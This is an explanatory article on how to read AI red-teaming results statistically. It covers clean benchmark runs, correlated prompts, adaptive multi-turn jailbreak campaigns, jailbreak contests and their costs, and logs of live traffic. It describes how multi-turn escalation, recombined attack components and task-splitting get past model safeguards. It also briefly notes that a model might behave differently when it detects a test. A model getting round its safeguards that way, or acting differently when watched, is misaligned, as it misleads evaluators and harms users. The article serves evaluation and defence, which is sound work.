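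Kaur calls the chance that a system with a given failure rate passes every prompt the false-certification probability.

| True failure rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% |

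AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A suite of that size will almost certainly expose a system that fails on average once in 100 prompts, which has only a 0.5 per cent chance of passing every prompt. But a system that fails once in 1,000 will pass every prompt 59.4 per cent of the time.

The 59.4 per cent is not the probability that a clean result is misleading, which also depends on how likely the system was to have such a failure rate before the test.

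### How far a clean result should change a reader's mind

A likelihood ratio compares how well two hypotheses predict the same result. Kaur compares an elevated failure rate, p, with an acceptable rate of half that, because a reduction by half is what safety reports most often claim. For a clean result on n prompts the ratio is

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio near 0 strongly favours the acceptable rate. For 520 prompts and an elevated rate of 1 in 100, the ratio is about 0.07, so a reader who had considered both rates equally likely should now give the elevated one a probability of about 7 per cent. If the elevated rate is 1 in 1,000, the ratio is 0.77, and the same reader should lower that probability only from 50 to 44 per cent.

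Solving for n gives the number of clean prompts that each claim requires. Kaur sets out the results as a ladder of claims:

| Claim | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The odds of the elevated rate fall by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A system with the elevated rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
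| The odds fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The table has no row for the weakest claim, an upper bound on the failure rate, because any number of prompts gives such a bound. The second row is calculated from the false-certification formula and the others from the likelihood ratio. Each tenfold drop in the failure rate requires about ten times as many prompts.

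Which row a regulator needs depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and both hypotheses start out equally likely, the odds that the system is unsafe must fall by a factor of 100. That takes 915 clean prompts at a rate of 1 in 100, which is feasible, and 92,097 at 1 in 10,000. The largest of the eight suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items, and it is a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, so it isn't designed to elicit harmful answers.

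Kaur assumes that nobody can run more than about 100,000 independent prompts. With that many, a clean result cannot halve the odds that a system has a given failure rate if that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. For rarer harms, Kaur wants developers to stop enlarging their benchmarks and rely on other evidence. The limit depends partly on what failure rate counts as acceptable. If "acceptable" meant that the system practically never failed, about half as many prompts would be enough, and the limit would drop to about 0.7 in 100,000. That is still too high for testing harms that occur once in a million prompts.

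CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is more sceptical and argues that current red teaming can't provide "any quantifiable results" about a model's risks. The ladder is a good answer to this for common failures, at least on prompts like those in the suite. Kaur also accepts Chouldechova and colleagues' objections to comparing attack success rates, but denies that these objections make benchmarks worthless.

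Showing that one model is safer than another takes more prompts than showing that a single model is fairly safe. If the old model fails on 1 per cent of prompts and the new one on 0.5 per cent, testers need about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the chance is 22.6 per cent. A result of "no significant change" from such a test is therefore weak evidence that the failure rate stayed the same.

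### No failures against one failure

Kaur shows that one observed failure is stronger evidence than a clean result only when failures are rare. With 520 prompts, the two results are equally strong evidence when the elevated rate is about 1 in 750, and above that rate the clean result is stronger. At 1 in 100, a clean result reduces the odds of the elevated rate by a factor of about 14, while a run with exactly one failure changes them by a factor of about 7. Kaur measures evidence in bits, or doublings of the odds, so the clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence.

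If the elevated failure rate is 1 in 100, a clean result and a single failure both favour the lower rate. A system with the elevated rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts, and one with half that rate two or three times. A single failure is fewer than expected at either rate, so it favours the lower one. A single failure favours the elevated rate but is weaker evidence than a clean result only when the elevated rate is between about 1 in 750 and 1 in 375.

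The rarer the harm, the more evidence a failure provides relative to a clean result. At 1 in 10,000, a failure provides about 26 times as much evidence, and a clean result provides almost none.

A reproducible failure also shows that the system can produce the harmful output, which likelihood ratios about failure rates do not establish. If one of the insurer's 520 prompts had produced a customer's address, the engineers would have a leak to fix, even though the run as a whole would still be evidence of a low failure rate.

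### Prompts that resemble each other

The calculations so far treat every prompt as independent, but writers of test suites often produce prompts by rewording a few templates. An assistant that refuses one version will probably refuse the next, so the second refusal adds less information than the first.

The usual correction divides the number of prompts by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the average size of a family of related prompts and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. If ρ is 0, the family members behave independently, and if it is 1, they all pass or fail together. Suppose the insurer's 520 prompts come in families of 10 with a correlation of 0.1. The design effect is then 1.9, and the 520 prompts count for about 274. With a correlation of 1, they would count for 52.

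Using 274 in the zero-failure formula would raise the upper bound from 0.57 to 1.09 per cent. Kaur warns that this is only a rough approximation and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary from family to family. That model gives a bound of about 0.82 per cent for the insurer's families, so the approximation overstates the correction here. The correction still matters, because 520 clean prompts from these families reduce the odds of a 1-in-100 failure rate only about sixfold, compared with tenfold on the ladder.

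The insurer can't estimate the correlation ρ from a run with no failures, because every result is the same. It would have to estimate ρ from a weaker system that fails some of the prompts, or assume a cautious value.

The MLCommons benchmark also contains related prompts. Maple and colleagues report results for eleven jailbreak techniques. If they applied each technique to all 264 requests, every model received 2,904 disguised prompts based on only 264 different requests. Using 2,904 in the formulas above would therefore overstate the evidence.

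*ShallowDefend* (2026), a paper on defending models in long conversations, shows how to report such results properly. It gives the number of dialogues in each of five test suites (500 to 1,400) and a 95 per cent interval for every safety score. The interval for the average across suites comes from repeatedly resampling whole groups of dialogues about the same behaviour. The paper also discloses that one score covers only 300 of the 537 dialogues.

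### Prompts or responses

When testers collect several responses to each prompt, a failure rate can count either prompts or responses. Anthropic's 2023 disclosure about Claude 2 left the unit unclear. The company announced that the model was "2x better" at giving harmless responses than Claude 1.3, according to an internal test. The model card gave more detail, which Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Claude 2 Is a Faster, Kinder, More Constricted Version* reported as problem responses in four of 328 cases. Kaur calculates that if each prompt counts as one trial, the 95 per cent interval for the failure rate runs from 0.33 to 3.09 per cent.

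But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total. The four cases are prompts, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. If Anthropic counted a prompt when at least one of its responses was harmful, the number is between 4 and 20, or 0.24 to 1.2 per cent of responses, but that counting rule is a guess. A claim about deployment requires the missing rate, because users receive individual responses.

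More recent work shows that the two units can give very different results. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 plainly harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five small open models. They first took the single answer each model generates when it always picks the most likely next word, then sampled 10,000 answers to each request with normal randomness. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent for Olmo-3-7B and from 1.6 to 74.0 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B.

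False alarms by the judge could explain part of the rise, since a rate of one per 10,000 responses would flag about 63 per cent of the requests. Olmo's figure was much lower, so false alarms were probably rarer than that, at least on its answers.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by counting each response as a trial and estimating a separate failure rate for each combination of prompt, model and temperature. However, a thousand responses to one prompt are evidence about that prompt only.

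### Test prompts and real messages

A confidence bound applies only to the pool the test prompts came from. If the insurer tests its assistant only in English, the assistant could disclose an address every time someone asks in Polish and still get a clean result. More English prompts would not reveal this. To draw a conclusion about real use, the insurer has to assume that real messages resemble the test prompts.

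Kaur tested this assumption for AdvBench and HarmBench, another public suite, by comparing their prompts with 9,089 messages that people had sent to chatbots. One comparison used the words in the text, and the other used a small language model's numerical representations of its meaning. Higher scores mean the texts are more alike. The benchmark prompts scored 0.18 and 0.19 when compared with each other, but about 0.06 on both measures when compared with the real messages.

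The real messages were a sample of ordinary use, such as requests for help with homework or code, so a set of harmful requests should look different from them. Kaur makes the same point and adds that the measurement does not show how far the benchmarks are from real attacks. They could be quite close, as their designers intended. Measuring that distance would take a large public collection of real attack messages, and Kaur knows of none.

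Small changes in the wording of a request can also affect the result. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. The estimated chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, it rose from about one in a million to 19 per cent on Microsoft's Phi-4. Phi-4 would almost certainly have passed a test that used only the original wording.

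Developers can also train a model to refuse the test's style of prompt. Three of the larger models in the MLCommons test gave fewer unsafe answers to disguised requests than to plain ones. Maple and colleagues offer several explanations, including that the judge made errors, that the models failed to understand the disguised requests, and that the models recognised the form of a jailbreak and refused regardless of the request inside. A model that refuses based on form would do well on known techniques but might do badly on a new one. MLCommons keeps its attack prompts secret to make training to the test harder, though it lets authorised auditors and trusted researchers review the evidence.

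A clean result on direct requests is even weaker evidence. In *ForesightSafety Bench*, most leading models rarely failed when testers asked directly. Under jailbreak attacks, some of them failed much more often, while the Claude models' failure rates stayed close to zero. Testing only direct requests would have made these models look nearly equal.

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that test sets contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, while deployed models answer billions a day. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) treats plain sampling as computationally infeasible for failure rates between about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Several research groups have therefore looked for ways to estimate such rates without waiting for failures to occur.

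Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, estimate the probability that each test prompt will produce a harmful output, even if the output they sampled was harmless. They take the ten highest probabilities, fit a line to them on a suitable scale, and extend it to predict how risky the riskiest prompt in a much larger set would be. When they used 900 prompts to predict this risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

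An estimate that could be off by a factor of ten is useful for deciding where to look for trouble, but it is too imprecise to certify that a rate is below a legal limit. In Jones and colleagues' tests of worst-case prompts, their method also underestimated the risk about a third of the time. The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same pool, and they developed it on Claude models that are now several generations old.

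Angell and colleagues estimate the risk of a single prompt with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample answers from this unsafe version, and let a judge mark the harmful ones. They weight each harmful answer by the probability that the original model would produce it divided by the probability that the unsafe version would. The average weight, with harmless answers counted as zero, estimates the original model's failure rate. About 500 samples are enough to estimate a rate of around 1 in 10,000, while plain sampling would need 10 to 20 times as many.

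This avoids part of the limit Kaur describes, since it does not rely on counting clean trials. But it requires access to the model's weights, which an outside auditor of a commercial model rarely has, and it still depends on the choice of prompts.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a different method, which searches for harmful answers to a prompt and adds up their probabilities. The sum is a guaranteed lower bound on the risk of a harmful answer, given the definition of harm. An auditor could use this bound to prove that a system is riskier than its developer claims, but not that it is safe.

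### What developers disclose, and a proposed template

Kaur reviewed nine public documents in which developers describe their models, including the GPT-4 technical report and the Claude Opus 4 system card. Only one result, evidently the Claude 2 figure, came with exact numbers of both failures and trials, though its unit is ambiguous. None of the documents gave the correlations needed to interpret the results. Kaur calls the review preliminary, and its newest document dates from May 2025, so it doesn't cover the disclosures that came with this year's models.

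*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) found a similar pattern in a small comparison of models. Attack success rates for a single attempt were at least partly available for 70 per cent of the models, but rates for 100 attempts were available for only 20 per cent. The models were not a random sample, so these percentages may not hold across the industry.

Kaur proposes a template of 22 fields for developers to complete for every model and harm category before they cite a clean result. The insurer's entries for some of the main fields might look like this:

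| Field | The insurer's entry |
|---|---|
| Harm category | Disclosure of another customer's personal details |
| Procedure and trial unit | Fixed suite; each prompt is one trial |
| Trials and failures | 520 and 0 |
| Responses per prompt | 1 |
| Correlation within families | 0.1, estimated on a weaker assistant |
| 95% upper bound | 0.57%; 0.82% after allowing for families |
| Likelihood ratio, 1 in 100 against 1 in 200 | 0.07; 0.16 after allowing for families |
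| Similarity to real messages | Not measured |
| Attack success on unfamiliar techniques | Not tested |
| Strongest claim supported | An assistant that fails on 1 in 100 such prompts would pass less than 5% of the time |

The last entry is much more modest than "our assistant blocked 100 per cent of attacks", but an auditor can check every step behind it.

The template uses m for the number of responses per prompt, then uses the same m in the correction for related prompts, where Kaur's own analysis uses family size. If the insurer filled in the template literally, with one response per prompt, it would get a design effect of 1 and could wrongly report all 520 prompts as independent. The template should ask for responses per prompt and family size separately.

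Developers already hold the counts the template requires, but several other fields call for new tests, so Kaur's claim that developers already hold all the required data is only partly true. One of these fields is how often the procedure finds the weakness in a positive control, a system known to have it. Another is how often it reports a weakness in an acceptable system, which Kaur admits is harder to estimate. A smaller company could reasonably start with the number of trials, the number of failures, the unit and the upper bound, since these take almost no effort to publish.

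*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) recommends three possible outcomes for a check on content moderation records: a finding, no finding, and uninformative. Evaluators should set the boundary between "no finding" and "uninformative" before they extract the data, so that nobody can move it after seeing the result. This approach would help with test suites that are too small. The insurer could decide in advance that it wants to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and that anything short of 2,995 independent prompts is uninformative. It would then record its 520 refusals as uninformative about that rate, even though they are good evidence against a rate of 1 in 100.

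## What attackers who adapt reveal

Real attackers read each answer and adjust their next attempt, as the insurer's testers did in March when they tried forty times to get one customer's address. Campaigns like this can find weaknesses that fixed prompts miss, but their results have to be counted differently.

### One campaign is one trial

The formulas for a clean result assume that trials are independent. In a campaign, attempt 14 depends on the answers to the first 13. If the tester has misunderstood how the assistant checks identity, all forty attempts may fail for that one reason. Kaur therefore counts a campaign as a single trial, even if an expert sends a hundred messages. A second trial requires a different tester or random seed, with nothing carried over from the first.

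Suppose none of the forty attempts produced the address. If the insurer counted them as forty trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate would be 7.2 per cent. If it counted them as one trial, the same bound on the chance that a similar campaign succeeds would be 95 per cent, which rules out almost nothing.

A failed campaign can still be good evidence if it would probably have succeeded against an unsafe system. Let q₁ be the chance that a campaign succeeds against a system with an unacceptable level of risk, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. Kaur measures the evidence from one failed campaign in bits:

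log₂[(1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁)]

Kaur calls this the campaign's discrimination. If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, a campaign fails 10 per cent of the time against the unsafe system and 90 per cent of the time against the safe one. A failed campaign is therefore nine times as likely if the system is safe, which amounts to 3.17 bits of evidence. A reader who had thought safe and unsafe equally likely should now put the probability that the system is unsafe at 10 per cent. Testers using a scripted suite would need about 4,400 clean prompts to get as much evidence when the elevated failure rate is 1 in 1,000.

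| Success rate on unsafe systems | Success rate on safe systems | Failed campaigns | Evidence of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 3.17 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 5 | 15.85 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 5 | 2.92 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Any number | 0 bits |

Kaur chose these rates to illustrate the formula and did not measure them. In the last row, the attackers succeed against unsafe systems as often as in the first row, but they succeed just as often against safe ones, so their failure is due to chance and gives no evidence about whether the system is safe. This could happen to the insurer if its judge counted trivial disclosures that even a well-protected assistant makes. An attack success rate for one system can't reveal the problem, because it doesn't show how the same attackers would do against a different system.

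### Checking that the testers could have succeeded

Kaur proposes using a positive control to estimate q₁, the success rate on unsafe systems. The insurer still has the March version of its assistant, which tells strangers that a named person has an open claim. It could hire ten testers who know nothing about the leak and have each run a separate campaign. If nine of them find the leak, the best estimate of q₁ is 0.9.

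With only ten campaigns, though, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 61 per cent, in which case a failed campaign against the new version provides about 1.2 bits of evidence instead of 3.17. The insurer also needs a figure for q₀. It could at least measure how often the judge raises a false alarm by running the same campaigns against a version with no access to customer records. An upper limit on q₀ is enough to calculate the minimum evidence that a failed campaign provides.

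The March leak may also be easier to find than whatever remains in the new version, so the insurer has to assume the control is a fair substitute. Kaur adds that a model might behave differently when it detects a test, which would make the rate measured on the control too high for the real target. According to Kaur, developers routinely build suitable reference models but almost never publish how often their testers succeed against them.

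Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests from an AI security company, covers a contest in November 2026 in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to AI models. They achieved 157,308 breaks, but only 1,179 participants achieved any. About three in four participants could therefore have reported a clean result on models that others in the same contest broke repeatedly. Many of them probably gave up early, and a professional tester should do better. But an auditor who receives a clean report from one tester has good reason to ask how that tester did on a system with a known weakness.

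### Single messages and whole conversations

Cisco, a networking and security company, tested 15 commercial models with both single prompts and multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker can respond to refusals by rewording the request, splitting it up or escalating gradually. Each model received 2,006 single prompts, and the 15 models together received 6,986 multi-turn attacks (Conley and Chang, 2026, *Proprietary Problems*).

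| Model | Attack success rate, single prompts | Attack success rate, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |

Nova 2 Lite has the lowest attack success rate of all 15 models in conversations, although on single prompts it appears about 15 times as vulnerable as Claude Opus 4.5. Its lead over Opus in conversations is too small to rely on, especially since the test included only 1,456 conversations, or about 97 per model. Conley and Chang calculate their margins of error as if each attack were a separate trial, but counting conversations would be more in line with Kaur's rule. Gemini 3 Pro's rise from 18 per cent on single prompts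 to 73 per cent in conversations is far too large for that choice to matter.

The gap between the two columns reflects differences between the two sets of attacks as well as the effect of adaptation. An attacker who has several turns can open with the single prompt that works best, so having more turns should never make a model harder to break. The drop in all three Nova models must therefore come from differences between the attacks, which may also explain part of the rise in other models. The more reliable finding is that the two sets rank the models differently. Cisco had earlier found that multi-turn attacks succeeded 2 to 10 times as often as single-turn attacks against eight open-weight models.

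Conley and Chang tested the models without the system prompts and filters that a finished product would have, and all of these models now have successors. Even so, their results clash with scripted scores for the same generation. Direct requests had a success rate of 0.00 against Claude Haiku 4.5 in ForesightSafety Bench, but Cisco's multi-turn attacks succeeded 13.53 per cent of the time. The two tests cover different harms, and Cisco's include milder ones such as profanity, but a buyer who had seen only the first score would probably not have expected about one attack in seven to succeed.

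A single setting could also make a large difference. Switching on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks from 88 to 43 per cent. Conley and Chang want suppliers to disclose such effects, since customers may not know that the setting affects safety.

Anthropic criticised single-prompt tests in a paper of 13 November 2026. Kumari describes one of the paper's examples in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. In it, a user claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but together they reveal preparations for a romance scam. Anthropic also objects to using refusal rates to measure safety. A model that refused every question about suicide would score well, although a person in distress may need a sympathetic answer and help finding human support.

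Anthropic's alternative is to have one AI model play the user and respond to the tested model's answers. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point in the conversation. This rule is sensible for catching gradual manipulation, but the judge's false alarms add up over a long conversation, as they do over repeated attempts. The model that plays the user also needs a positive control, because the tested model would pass many tests against an unconvincing fraudster.

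### What a crowd of attackers can do

In an earlier Gray Swan contest, block rates were very high when counted by attempt but very low when counted by attacker goal. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, thousands of people attacked 22 anonymised models, many of which could use simulated tools. Participants tried to elicit 44 target behaviours, such as revealing a secret or taking a forbidden action, and competed for $171,800 in prizes funded by sponsors.

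Gray Swan (2025) counted about 62,000 successful attacks in 1.8 million attempts. The success rate per chat ranged from 1.47 per cent for the most robust model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, to 6.49 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B. Counted by chat, the most robust model blocked 98.5 per cent of attacks. But participants elicited every target behaviour from every model many times, so all 22 models had a block rate of zero when counted by behaviour.

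Five participants in the contest tied for first place with 924 unique breaks each. If a unique break means one behaviour on one model, 968 were possible, and each of the five found 95 per cent of them within a month. The huge number of attempts therefore does not fully explain the attackers' success. The contest gives some idea of what one skilled and persistent person can do, which the average over 1.8 million attempts obscures.

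The models in that contest are now old, and break rates per attempt on the best current models look lower. In the November 2026 contest, rates ranged from 0.3 per cent for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. But part of the apparent progress may come from a change of unit, because the 2025 figures are per chat and the 2026 figures are per message, and a chat can contain many messages.

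In Gray Swan's benchmarks, a single jailbreak attempt against GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds 1.4 per cent of the time on chemical weapons and 2.9 per cent on biological weapons. iAfrica reports that the company found that such safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

### The price of a first break

Some testers report how much money or time it took to break a system, which is closer to what an attacker wants to know. FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard reports this cost in dollars. Its testers split more than 60 publicly known techniques into components, then recombined them into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones for each of four models. They were looking for universal jailbreaks, which work on more than three quarters of a domain's harmful requests.

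| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 |
| Estimated cost of finding one | about $58 | about $278 | above $14,200 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that a jailbreak for Grok's weakest domain, cybersecurity, cost $24. Some of the working components came from public forums and code repositories, where a person could find them in about 15 minutes.

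FAR.AI bases its headline prices on an attacker who makes little effort. If that means the random search, which succeeded about once in 16 attacks on Grok and once in 56 on Gemini, the prices imply $4 to $5 per attack. At the success rates in the table, an expert would have needed one or two attacks, or roughly $5 for Grok and $11 for Gemini, plus the expert's wages. This is a reconstruction from the published totals, but it illustrates how strongly the price depends on whose skill and time it includes.

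The $14,200 figure is a lower limit because FAR.AI stopped without finding a universal jailbreak. If Fable 5 or Sol had been as vulnerable as Gemini, 1,000 random attacks would almost certainly have produced at least one, so finding none is strong evidence that the models really differ. It is much weaker evidence about attackers who adapt, because FAR.AI deliberately left out the more complex and expensive dynamic attacks.

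The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its own experts take to jailbreak a model. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of its researchers, compares two models released six months apart. The first took about 10 minutes to break and the second more than 7 hours. The time also depends on the subject. On one model, the team needed about 5 hours for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Across the latest models from different developers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to 5 hours. By the talk in December 2025, the team had broken every model it had tried.

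Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric", and each figure appears to come from a single successful campaign, which is one reason for caution. If two models are equally hard to break and attacks on them have the same constant chance of success per minute, the chance that the second takes at least r times as long as the first is 1/(1 + r). That is about 2 per cent for the 42-fold gap between 10 minutes and 7 hours, so luck is an unlikely explanation. For a tenfold gap it is 9 per cent, and comparing several developers makes such a gap more likely to appear by chance.

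The 10 minutes don't include the time someone else spent finding the attack, because the team used a public one it already knew. A model that takes 7 hours to break today may take 10 minutes once the method is public. But the testers had six more months of experience when they attacked the second model, so the 7 hours may understate how much the safeguards improved.

#### When a higher block rate means a cheaper attack

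Suppose one assistant blocks 99 per cent of attempts, each attempt costs 2 cents, and nothing stops the attacker from trying again. The attacker needs 100 attempts on average, which cost $2. A second assistant blocks 95 per cent, but it suspends an account after three attempts, and a new account costs $20. The chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is about 14 per cent, so the attacker needs about seven accounts on average, which cost $140. Breaking the second assistant therefore costs about 70 times as much, despite its lower block rate.

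The cost of breaking a system reflects account suspensions, slow responses and the advantage of a skilled attacker, none of which appear in a percentage of blocked prompts. Testers also can't make a system look better on this measure by adding thousands of easy attempts at trivial goals. But a clumsy tester who wastes money will make any system look expensive to break. FAR.AI therefore says that its figures describe an attacker with FAR.AI's own tools. Its figures and the Institute's are most useful for comparing models that the same team tested in the same way.

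Cost is also a poor guide to what happens after the first break. A universal jailbreak that costs $14,200 to find may cost almost nothing to reuse. The average cost of a success is the relevant figure for a single theft of one customer's address. If thousands of people could copy the method, the insurer would also want to know how quickly the gap could be detected and closed.

### Successes of unequal weight

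Percentages and prices usually give every successful attack the same weight. Gray Swan's 2025 contest counted it as a break when a model did all of a student's homework against instructions, and also when a model made every file on a computer readable and writable by any user. FAR.AI set a demanding standard for how widely a jailbreak had to work, but did not assess how useful the output would have been to a real attacker.

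The Frontier Model Forum's November 2026 framework tries to separate these questions for jailbreaks in cybersecurity. It has four scores, each from 0 to 3, according to Tom's Hardware.

| Score | What 0 means | What 3 means |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak offers nothing beyond existing tools and models | The model is about as capable in an attack as it would be without safeguards |
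| Capability scope | It works for one specific action or target | It works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | A skilled person must steer it throughout | A novice can use it with little effort to automate an attack |
| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a great deal of money, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up and use it |

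The first two scores describe severity and the last two likelihood. The framework combines them into a rating from low to critical, but capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling. Suppose jailbreak A has scores of 3, 1, 1 and 0, and jailbreak B has 0, 3, 3 and 3. B has the higher total, but the framework would not rank it above A because B gives attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere. A plain attack success rate counts A and B as one success each, so if the log contains a hundred variants of B and one of A, the rate will almost entirely reflect B.

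FAR.AI's price mostly measures discovery, and its three-quarters criterion measures scope within a domain. Neither covers capability gain, so the Forum's scores can add that to a leaderboard. But assessing capability gain requires expert judgement about what attackers can already do, which leaves room for more of the disputes over severity that Gleave complains about.

The baseline for capability gain includes other AI models with weaker safeguards. This helps a developer decide what to fix first, because an attacker who can get the same help from a competitor's model gains little from a new jailbreak. But one model with weak safeguards can then lower the severity ratings of jailbreaks in all the others. A regulator concerned with the total danger to the public would want to know about a capability that attackers can get from five models, even if each developer rates its own jailbreak at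 zero. The Forum says that a jailbreak rated zero is not necessarily harmless and that ordinary policies and security ratings should deal with it.

### What scripted tests do better

Scripted tests are still useful. Even without adaptation, they can show a difference between how a model handles ordinary requests and how it handles known attacks. MLCommons reports that all 39 models in its standardised test did worse under jailbreak attack than in their ordinary safety rating.

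Scripted tests are also cheap. Erez and colleagues ran 25 categories of attack for less than $15, while FAR.AI's search produced no result on the strongest models at an estimated cost of $14,200. For common failures, a scripted test can produce more evidence than a campaign. Kaur calculates that 520 prompts without a failure provide 3.78 bits of evidence against a failure rate of 1 in 100, compared with 3.17 bits for one failed campaign in the example above. The first figure concerns the failure rate on a pool of prompts, while the second concerns whether a determined attacker would succeed. An insurer worried about careless disclosures needs evidence about the failure rate as well.

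Repeatability matters most when something changes. Suppose the insurer reruns its 520 prompts after the supplier updates the model, and 12 that used to pass now fail. The engineers know which 12 and can start looking for the cause. If a new campaign succeeded where the last one failed, they would first have to work out whether the assistant had become weaker or the tester was better. Kumari reports that Anthropic's paper distinguishes tests that observe a model's behaviour from tests of whether a particular change affected it, and fixed prompts are well suited to the second kind.

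Conley and Chang also recommend scripted tests for this. In their single-prompt results, failures were concentrated in a few techniques. Impersonation had the highest success rate, at 37.5 per cent across all models. They propose holding back a release if the success rate rises by more than 3 percentage points for any of the three most effective techniques or the three weakest types of content.

The 3-point threshold is probably too tight. Conley and Chang chose it because the largest margin of error for any model was 2.11 points, but that margin applies to all 2,006 prompts together. If only 200 of them used impersonation, the margin at a success rate of 37.5 per cent would be almost 7 points. Reusing the same prompts removes some of this noise, but a developer who follows the rule should first run the suite several times on an unchanged model to see how much the result varies.

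Developers can turn attacks found through adaptive testing into scripted tests. Gray Swan gave the AI companies that sponsored its 2025 contest the full set of attacks so that they could build tests for their next models. Such tests are a cheap way to check for known weaknesses, but they become less informative about new ones as developers train models against them. The insurer could run its scripted suite on every update and pay for a few independent campaigns, with a positive control, before a major release.

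### Who sells the tests

Most organisations that publish these results also do business with the companies that need them. Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which sells AI Defense, a product for securing AI systems. According to Frontier's *Cisco Links Mythos AI Red Teaming to Agent Economics* (2026), Cisco is adding Anthropic's Claude Mythos to that product. Conley and Chang's report ranks Anthropic's models alongside competitors' and suggests that buyers either require multi-turn results from vendors or commission independent tests. The advice is reasonable given the evidence above, and following it would also help Cisco's sales.

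FAR.AI is a non-profit, but Gleave acknowledges that it tests unreleased models for many leading developers. It also showed its leaderboard findings to the four companies before publication. The UK AI Security Institute has no product to sell, but it works closely with most leading developers. Davies mentions joint work on OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers.

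Gray Swan sells security to businesses and helps AI companies protect their models. The sponsors of its 2025 contest included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Institute. Seven of the 22 models remained anonymous in the results at their developers' request, so a buyer could not use the results for those models. The company relaunched its contest in October 2026 with $300,000 in prize money (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

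Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls what it publishes. It is also releasing 12 new benchmarks it developed with Nvidia. In Gray Swan's prompt injection test, attackers compromised Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL within 15 attacks 94.3 per cent of the time, the worst result of any model, so the partnership does not seem to have led to a flattering score for Nvidia.

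## What logs of live traffic show

Testers know how many attacks they made, but the operator of a live service knows only about the attacks that people or software detected. If a company reports that it blocked 99 per cent of attacks last quarter, the figure is a share of detected attacks, so it isn't comparable to a test score even when the filter and the formula are the same.

### The missing denominator

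Suppose 100 people each attack the insurer's assistant once in a month, and the safeguards stop 80 of them. The true block rate is 80 per cent, but to calculate it the insurer would have to know about all 20 successful attacks. Someone who has just obtained a stranger's address has no reason to report it, and the log records the exchange as an ordinary answered question.

If the safeguards stop a share b of attacks, and the insurer's staff later discover a share d of the successful ones, the dashboard will show a block rate of

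b / [b + d(1 − b)]

| Successful attacks that staff discover | Attacks the insurer knows about | Block rate on the dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 100 | 80% |
| 10 of 20 | 90 | 89% |
| 2 of 20 | 82 | 98% |
| 0 of 20 | 80 | 100% |

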